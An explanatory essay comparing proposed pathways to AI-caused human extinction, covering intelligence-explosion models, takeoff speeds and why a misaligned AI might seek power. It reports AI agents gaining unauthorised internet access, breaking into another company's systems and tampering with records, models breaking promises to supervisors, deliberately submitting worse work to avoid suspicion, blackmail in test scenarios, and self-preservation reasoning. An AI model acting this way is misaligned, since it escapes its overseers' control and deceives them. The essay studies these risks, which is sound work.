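# How AI might cause human extinction: a comparison of the proposed pathways

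## What counts as AI-caused human extinction, and what is a pathway to it?

AI-caused human extinction is the death of every human being as a result of the development or use of artificial intelligence. Nothing close to it has happened, so the people who study it rely on arguments, scenarios and estimates, and they disagree about most of them. In 2023 hundreds of scientists, AI developers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not explain how extinction would happen. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, note that many people respond to such warnings with "But how?" The proposed answers range from a single machine that outwits everyone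 within weeks to years of ordinary commerce and politics in which nobody means any harm.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. Writers call a takeoff fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years. AI systems may come to do AI research themselves, so that each gain speeds up the next. Writers call this kind of takeoff an intelligence explosion, or "foom" on the online forums where much of this debate takes place.

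Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out their goals line by line, so a system can end up pursuing something that nobody chose. Such a system is misaligned, though it need not be hostile or conscious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes one kind of misalignment, in which a system finds an unexpected way to score well on the measure its developers gave it, satisfying their instructions but defeating their purpose. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but the worry about extinction concerns far more powerful systems. According to Lawfare's summary, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist in the field, expects that people will fail to invent alignment techniques good enough to keep such systems from killing everyone.

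In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against human wishes. Humanity might survive one, as conquered populations usually have, so a takeover would not necessarily cause extinction. People often blur the two when they quote their p(doom), or probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, without saying which catastrophe they mean.

### Three endpoints

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes that public debate tends to run together:

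- Human extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible civilizational collapse: people may remain alive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization.
- Permanent human disempowerment: people may remain alive and even prosperous, but they have permanently lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, along with any realistic way of getting it back.

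These definitions are strict. A catastrophe that kills billions is not extinction if anyone survives. Even a population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct, and concluding that it will be requires assumptions about biology and about what technology the survivors still have. Collapse is irreversible only if recovery has become impossible. A society that stays poor for three centuries may still recover in the fourth, and it does not have to rebuild today's institutions to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the term "disempowerment" for cases in which people have permanently lost the ability to take back decisions they handed to machines or to other people. Most everyday delegation doesn't qualify, because people can still change the arrangement later.

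Definitions of extinction differ. Some forecasting questions count a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction. Critch and Tsimerman write about "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, and deliberately leave out extinction that happens because people stop having children.

The wider term "existential catastrophe" covers all three endpoints and means an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", not *Homo sapiens* (quoted in *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed survey by ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025). By that wording, a world with no humans but with flourishing successors might not be a catastrophe, which matters for one of the pathways below.

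Extinction is also far more severe than what researchers call a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites two thresholds for that term. One is ten million deaths, roughly 0.1% of the people now alive, or ten trillion dollars of damage. The other is the loss of 10% of the world's population, which would still leave more than seven billion survivors.

### Why an argument for disaster is not yet an argument for extinction

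Humans are numerous and adaptable, and they live almost everywhere. To end the species, ÓhÉigeartaigh writes, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all these places and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. By one estimate ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, but the survivors' descendants are alive today.

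*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a harmful process from starting, because people tend to avoid and discourage whatever hurts them. Response keeps a disaster from becoming global once people have noticed it. If both fail, resilience may keep some people alive, since some live in remote places and some have years of stored food, and the few survivors might rebuild. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction therefore has to explain how the process starts, how it becomes global despite efforts to stop it, and how it reaches everybody. Accounts of AI catastrophe tend to concentrate on how the process starts, and often give the weakest explanation of how it reaches everybody, which is the part specific to extinction.

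Sienicki and Sienicki express a similar point as an identity in probability. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids all three endpoints once C has occurred. Then:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without C)

The last term covers outcomes that arrive without a great disaster, such as a slow and permanent loss of influence. The same identity works for extinction alone if Q becomes the probability that at least some people survive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and the chance that somebody survives it is 95%. The probability of extinction through catastrophe is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. Evidence that AI systems are dangerous may raise the 10%, but lowering the 95% requires an argument about survivors. Since extinction is only one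 of the three endpoints, nobody can consistently give it a higher probability than existential catastrophe as a whole.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, led a small team that studied whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), he writes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction.

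The team stopped short of "impossible" partly because an AI differs from a disease or a famine, which runs its course regardless of who is left. An AI that aimed to cause extinction could keep acting after society had collapsed, provided it could run without human help, which the team listed among the conditions for success. How reassuring the figure of 800,000 survivors is therefore depends on which pathway led to the disaster.

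### A typical list of pathways

People who try to explain p(doom) often begin with a list. A representative one is *Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)*, a post on the forum LessWrong and on the Substack newsletter Midwit Alignment. Its author suspects that people give such different probabilities partly because they have different stories in mind, and sets out seven of them, each with a brisk verdict:

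- Foom: an AI crosses a critical threshold, improves itself within minutes or days, and kills everyone shortly afterwards. The author calls this extremely unlikely.
- Terminator: an AI ignores its creators' directions and decides to take over the world and kill people. Very unlikely.
- Alignment Failure: developers build an AI that looks good but has subtly misstated goals, and it carries them out to a bad end. Not likely.
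- AI Race: companies or states hurry to build the most powerful AI before their rivals do, and in the post's story the result is a war that nobody survives. The author considers this the most likely form of doom.
- Vulnerable World: AI puts the power to kill everyone within reach of many people, and sooner or later somebody uses it. The author ranks this with the AI Race as the most plausible.
- Economic Competition: machines take all the jobs, and people run through their savings and starve. This, in the author's view, "can't happen".
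- Gradual Replacement: humans merge with machines or upload their minds, until few people of the present kind are left. Either virtually certain or 0%, depending on whether one counts it as extinction.

The post is informal and its stories are half jokes, with a sentence or two of reasoning behind most verdicts, but it is a useful example here. It calls foom extremely unlikely and also ranks it as the scenario most likely to end in extinction. Both can be true, because the first claim is about how likely the scenario is to happen, and the second is about how likely it is that nobody survives if it does. A list with one verdict per scenario doesn't separate these two probabilities.

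### Pathways, contributing conditions and means of killing

The larger difficulty is that the seven headings describe different kinds of things. "Foom" describes how fast AI advances, and speed alone gives an AI no reason to hurt anyone. "Terminator" and "Alignment Failure" concern why an AI would act against people. "AI Race" and "Economic Competition" describe social pressures that lead people to deploy AI, whether or not they think it wise. The stories under the headings also include physical causes of death, such as weapons, disease and hunger, and "Vulnerable World" is mostly about access to the means of causing such deaths. "Gradual Replacement" names an outcome, so it fits none of these descriptions well.

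Other lists have the same problem. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* describes a prediction market (a site where people bet on future events) on how AI would kill everyone, if it did. The options include a "slow squeeze", in which AI gradually monopolises resources, and an engineered pandemic. These options can overlap because the first is a process and the second is a cause of death. An AI could squeeze people out of most of the economy and then kill them with a pandemic. The academic literature is tidier, but its categories also vary. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews more than a dozen overviews, which sort the risks under two, three, four or six headings, and judges the categories "fairly subjective".

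In one hypothetical scenario, two companies each believe that the other is a month away from superintelligence. One of them skips its remaining safety tests and hands its research over to its own AI, which designs a far more capable successor within weeks. The successor has a goal that nobody at the company intended, and it hides this until people can no longer stop it. It then takes over power stations, factories and farmland for its own projects, and everyone starves.

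That story is an AI Race, a Foom and an Alignment Failure all at once. Two people who believe exactly this story could file it under different headings and think they disagree. Someone who estimated the risk under each heading and added up the results would count this story three times.

Changing the story one piece at a time shows which pieces matter to the outcome. Without the rival company, it still ends in extinction if the remaining company skips its tests out of carelessness. If the events take five years instead of weeks, it may still end that way, though people would have many more chances to notice and intervene. Replacing starvation with disease changes little except how people die. But if the successor has the goal its developers intended, this particular story no longer ends in extinction, because nothing leads the successor to clear the farmland.

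A pathway is a causal story that leads from the development of AI to extinction. A contributing condition makes a pathway more likely, faster or harder to interrupt, but isn't enough to kill everyone on its own. A means of killing is the physical process by which people die, and several pathways can share one. In the invented story, the misaligned AI's seizure of power is the pathway, the race and the fast takeoff are contributing conditions, and starvation is the means. Chin makes a similar distinction, starting with a hazard (a potential source of harm, such as a dangerous capability in an AI model) and following the steps from there to an event and then to its consequences.

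Several researchers distinguish pathways from conditions in a similar way. Grey and Segerie sort the causes of AI risk into misuse by people, misalignment, and systemic effects that no single actor intends. They treat races, accidents, corporate indifference and coordination failures separately, as "risk amplifiers" that worsen all three. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "risk factors" for conditions, such as bad global governance, that weaken the layers of defence against extinction without directly threatening it. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a reference page by a group that studies the future of AI, lists a sudden jump in AI performance as a reason to think the risk is larger "if it exists", not as a scenario.

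However, competition can be either a pathway or an amplifier, depending on the scenario. AI Impacts counts destructive competition as a scenario in its own right, while Grey and Segerie treat race dynamics as an amplifier. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, states hand their border defences to fleets of drones with automatic rules for retaliation, one violation triggers another, and the escalation ends in a war that kills almost everyone. The race is the pathway in this scenario, because the drones do what their owners set them up to do and the war would not happen without the rivalry between states.

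Critch and Tsimerman avoid the problem by classifying omnicides according to who, if anyone, intends to kill. Their answers are nobody, states, other institutions, individuals, or the AI itself, and by construction every possible omnicide falls under at least one. This works well for assigning responsibility but is less useful for comparing mechanisms, because the case in which nobody intends to kill covers very different processes. In their example of this case, robots take over the labour force, then outnumber human voters, and eventually stop farming because solar panels pay better than crops. People lose both their wages and their political power, and the classification gives no way to tell which loss was fatal.

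### The pathways under comparison

Six pathways account for most of the disagreement about how AI could end the species:

- Rapid self-improvement, in which AI that does AI research pulls so far ahead that it can take control before anyone responds.
- A seizure of power by misaligned AI, at whatever speed, because people stand in the way of its goals.
- A race between companies or states, which leads them to deploy AI they would otherwise hold back, or to fight each other with it.
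- Economic displacement, in which human labour becomes worth too little to support the people who depend on it.
- Gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step in the economy, government and culture until they have no influence left, with no seizure of power.
- Gradual replacement, in which biological humans dwindle while AIs, uploaded minds or heavily modified descendants take their place.

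The list includes rapid self-improvement and races because some people consider each the main route to extinction, though both are often contributing conditions. It does not include deliberate mass killing by people who use AI as a weapon (the post's "Vulnerable World") as a separate pathway, because humans intend the harm and the remedies are largely to control access to weapons and dangerous knowledge.

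## Could AI that improves itself rapidly take control before anyone can respond?

Rapid self-improvement is the oldest of these pathways. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'." *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) takes this claim as a starting point.

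In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that an AI that could rewrite its own code might go from unremarkable to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours, and that the goals it had at that moment would decide the future. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wider public and extended it to competing projects. Such projects are often months apart, so if takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the leader may finish before the runner-up has begun. The leader could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.

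Self-improving AI would cause extinction in this way only if AI progress accelerated sharply, the leader turned its lead into control, and whoever had control used it in a way that killed everyone. Most recent research is about the acceleration.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one project could advance faster than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that a modest change in design can bring an enormous gain in ability, since human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. He added that humans never had the chance to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could improve the system that makes the improvements. He compared this to a nuclear pile, which does little until each fission triggers, on average, slightly more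 than one further fission.

Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from a vast stock of separate tools and pieces of knowledge that many people build and trade. A firm that tried to invent everything itself would fall behind firms that bought and copied from others. Farming and industry each sped up the growth of the world economy many times over. The people who adopted them first gained a lot, but their neighbours copied them, and no single group took over the world. Hanson expected AI to spread similarly.

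Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree mainly about whether progress in AI depends on a few general insights that one team can keep to itself or on many small ones that leak. Events since 2008 have partly contradicted both views. Yudkowsky's scenario allowed for a small team with a clever design. However, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier AI companies are now deploying more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Hanson expected many specialised systems from many suppliers, but a handful of companies have built general-purpose models and are using them to speed up their own research. Any feedback loop would therefore start inside a few very large firms.

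### The growth model

In such a loop, better AI adds to the research workforce, but each discovery makes the next one harder. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two copies. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, and if that pattern continues, each later doubling is quicker than the last. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before it.

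Researchers usually express this with a growth model from economics. Let A be the level of AI software and R the amount of research effort. Then:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress, while a lower value means people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, growth slows as A rises.

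The ratio r = λ/β is the "returns to research effort", roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. But if AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers that can run, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1.

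The table shows how long successive doublings take when λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 16.2 |
| Third | 6.0 | 12 | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 29.3 |
| Fifth | 3.0 | 12 | 39.4 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 34 months | 60 months | 119 months |

At r = 2, β is 0.5, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, and the next doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. The doubling times, 12 + 8.5 + 6 + ... months, never total more than about 41 months. Taken literally, this means software in the model reaches infinity at that date. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, and the total grows without limit.

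Progress could still be fast with r below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that at r = 0.7, if the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slows. Full automation could also speed up research suddenly, because so many AI systems would start doing research at once. Chan and colleagues divide the text that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the amount an AI model produces in a researcher's working day, and get the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people that frontier companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing to run than present systems, and Eth and Davidson warn that it might need far more. If an AI needed thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand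 people.

### Why growth stops short of infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, and gives two main reasons why the curve must bend. One is that each trip around the loop takes time, because an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute anything. A quantity that improves in finite steps can become infinite in finite time only if the time per step shrinks towards zero. In the r = 2 example, the sixth doubling would take about two months. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so staying on the curve from then on would require shorter runs or more than one doubling per run. Ord thinks it more likely that the time per loop will fall to some minimum, after which growth will continue at a fast but steady exponential rate.

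The other reason is that software has a ceiling, because even the best possible program can extract only so much from a given chip, and some knowledge comes only from experiments in the physical world. But the ceiling may be very high. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that an explosion starting from a GPT-6-level system could increase efficiency 100,000-fold. The r = 2 curve reaches that level about four days before its 41-month limit, so a ceiling there would prevent infinite growth but change only those last few days of the curve.

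### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the number of people working on them has grown. Eth and Davidson report estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, with linear programming (a standard optimisation method) at 1.1 and data efficiency in reinforcement learning at 1.6.

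Later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues use, gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Averaging the underlying figures, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed constant and nothing else slowed it. But two of the three 90% ranges include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7, so the data are also compatible with progress slowing down.

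The central estimates of r may also be inaccurate. They come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high for a period with fixed hardware. Counting published authors is a crude measure of research effort and could bias the estimates in either direction. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

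Another problem is that the basic model treats research effort as a single quantity, so that enough mediocre researchers always add up to one excellent one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each unit of computing power. Both have to improve quickly, because efficient AI still has to wait for people to do the tasks it cannot do, and AI that takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient has to divide a fixed supply of chips among them.

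Each kind of progress then has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw values from these ranges. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, so the 49% is not a forecast.

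### The compute bottleneck

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments run on chips. A million automated researchers sharing the chips that a few thousand people use now might spend most of their time waiting for results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this objection with 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

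Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other in research. If it is above 1, plentiful researchers can make up for scarce chips, perhaps by choosing their experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the supply of chips limits research output no matter how many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu looked at how the companies changed their mix of staff and computing power as chips became cheaper relative to wages, and got an elasticity of 2.58. By that measure, a shortage of chips would not seriously limit research.

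They then reran the analysis, assuming that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest current models. Experiments of that size have become more expensive over time. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. Under this assumption, better algorithms would not remove the limit, because they make the experiments and the largest models more efficient by the same proportion.

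The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

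Whether a software-only explosion is possible depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, and automated researchers might learn to do it better. If they can't, even a high r would not produce a software-only explosion, but AI would still progress because companies keep buying chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total supply of AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year. A compute bottleneck would tie AI progress to that growth, which is rapid but far slower than foom.

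### How much AI research does AI already do?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of task. They were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

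Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over. It also reports that the researchers responsible for the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers who worked on later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas they named.

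Chan and colleagues cite a similar trend reported by Anthropic. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

These numbers show partial automation, which may have a limited effect on overall speed. When AI takes over the easy parts of a job, people spend more of their time on the hard parts, which then determine how quickly the work gets done. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this in September, naming computing power and tasks that are difficult to automate as possible constraints. By then the company's agents were logging 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, but they rarely did high-level planning.

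Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They measure AI capabilities with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%, based on how much engineers say AI has sped up their work. So the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but its strength has been increasing, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it could cross the threshold soon.

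### From a fast lead to a decisive one

Even a true intelligence explosion would not automatically put anyone in charge of the world. The size of the lead matters, and acceleration turns the same lead in time into a growing gap in capability, which is the arithmetic behind Bostrom's point about rivals. Suppose a rival follows the r = 2 curve exactly six months behind the leader. The leader's software is about 1.5 times as good as the rival's after a year, five times as good after three years, and sixteen times as good after 39 months. Under steady growth, with a doubling every 12 months, the ratio would stay at 1.4.

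By the same arithmetic, the advantage is temporary. If the leader's software hits a ceiling at a 100,000-fold gain, it will briefly be about 2,000 times as good as the rival's, but the rival will reach the same ceiling six months later. The leader would have to use its software to take control of the world or stop the rival within those six months.

History gives some reason to doubt that a large technical lead is enough to take control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to conquer the world. Bostrom replied that governments hold back for reasons that might not restrain an AI, such as moral scruples, fear of failure and the difficulty of getting many people to cooperate. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly outthink the others. They suggest that an intelligence explosion could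 turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

**Theft and copying.** An AI model is a set of files, and a rival who steals them gets years of work at once. Ideas also spread when employees change jobs or companies publish their methods. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. This supports Hanson, but the estimate comes from a period of fairly steady progress in which companies sell access to their best systems. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion could keep its newest models to itself. A thief would need enough chips to run the stolen copy, which would be out of date within weeks. Weak security could also help the AI itself, because an AI able to copy itself onto other people's computers would be harder to shut down.

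**Factories and robots.** Software can improve in an afternoon, but power stations, chip plants and robots take months or years to build. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes the feedback loop in which AI improves software from slower loops in which it improves chip technology and chip production. Until the slower loops are under way, an AI with superhuman software would depend on machines that people own and maintain. Chan and colleagues add that new technologies need physical experiments, specialised materials and often regulatory approval, which an AI cannot bypass by reasoning alone.

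This is a serious obstacle to taking over in days, but an AI might get around some of it by paying, persuading or deceiving people into doing physical work. The delays also affect defenders. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines and deliver them person by person. Slow factories may therefore do more to prevent an AI from running the world than from doing great damage.

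### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered an influential alternative to foom. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving itself, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse at it. That system would already be very valuable, so many companies would be using it and the world would be changing quickly. When the extremely capable AI arrived, it would face competitors and institutions with powerful AI of their own.

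Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be unprecedented, since the world economy has never doubled in four years. Christiano thought a slow takeoff would bring large changes sooner than a fast one would, because weaker systems would have major effects first.

Yudkowsky's example of humans and chimpanzees challenges this, since a small change seems to have produced a sudden leap in ability. Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so large gains were still easy to make. AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can, so they should leave fewer such gains for the next one.

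The evidence from AI companies so far fits Christiano's account better. AI took over parts of the research process before it could do all of it, several firms reached this stage at about the same time, and the effects were measurable months in advance. However, Cunningham and colleagues describe how the warning signs might fail. AI could become very good at the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the results, without becoming much better at most other work. Research inside the companies would then speed up while the wider economy barely changed, and anyone waiting for a four-year doubling of world output would miss it. An AI with only those skills would be poorly equipped to take over, but the danger would grow if the faster research later produced broader abilities.

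### What speed changes

An intelligence explosion that takes two years leaves time for responses that one lasting a week does not. Chan and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 as an example of AI acting outside its intended limits. By their account, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests coordinated through a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training and tightened its security and monitoring. People could investigate and respond because the agents' successors were not arriving every few days.

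Ord describes how rapid self-improvement could produce bigger jumps between one model and the next, giving society less opportunity to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A single misaligned AI could also deliberately corrupt all the systems that came after it. AI might speed up safety research too, but some of the slowest steps involve people discussing what to do and reaching agreement.

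Whether rapid self-improvement causes harm depends on what the AI, or the people directing it, are trying to achieve. If the AI did what well-meaning developers intended, it could bring medical cures years or decades sooner. If it obeyed a small group that wanted power, the result could be a dictatorship, but most people would survive unless the group chose to kill them.

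## Why would a powerful AI act against human survival?

People who worry about an AI takeover usually argue that training could give a system a goal its developers did not intend, and that almost any such goal would give a capable system reasons to gain power and stop people from switching it off. Critics dispute both claims. Researchers now have some experimental evidence on the first and a growing number of incidents that bear on the second, but none of this evidence involves a system that could overpower humanity.

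### How an AI could acquire the wrong goal

One cause is a badly chosen measure of success. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove round it in circles, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored higher than human players.

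An AI can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran straight past it. Its training scores had not revealed the problem, because running right and collecting the coin had always earned the same reward.

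Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training language models, could also give a model the wrong goal. An automated grader scores the model's answers, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A model that can infer that a grader exists may learn to aim for high scores instead of what its developers want. Both goals usually lead to the same answers, so ordinary tests cannot tell such a model from a well-behaved one.

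Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only by using a certain file-editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

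A snapshot of the model from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The gap also grew in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report. The late snapshots also sided more with the grader on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code, while their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little.

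These results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and companies normally add safety training before they release a model. Wanting good grades is also very different from wanting to rule the world, but according to Højmark and colleagues, a model that values approval for its own sake could eventually try to seize control of the process that awards it. Alternatively, a model might seek approval as a means, behaving well so that developers leave its real goal alone until it has more influence. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these motives, and only the second involves the patient deception found in most takeover stories.

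An AI that learns from human writing could still have a wrong goal, though many people find this implausible. Today's language models rarely misunderstand a request as badly as the fatally literal machines in early discussions of AI risk, but they can understand what people want without wanting it themselves. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would not make it try to win, even once it knew that other players want to. One of the late o3 snapshots behaved much like this. In its written reasoning, it recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded a broken promise as a serious failure and noted that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed. It then broke its promise without telling the supervisor.

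Human writing also contains bad examples. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had earlier found leading models taking harmful actions in invented scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now attributes the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says its newer models no longer behave this way. That is good evidence that developers can remove a bad tendency once they have seen it, but it is less reassuring about tendencies that a model conceals. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

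### Why many different goals could lead to the same conflict

Suppose somebody gives an AI the job of proving as many theorems as possible. It will prove more if it has more computers, none if somebody turns it off, and fewer if somebody changes its goal to writing poetry. So a system that plans ahead has reasons to acquire resources, keep running and protect its goal, and it would have much the same reasons if its job were curing diseases or making paperclips. Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed this argument. Bostrom called the idea instrumental convergence, where "instrumental" means useful as a step towards something else.

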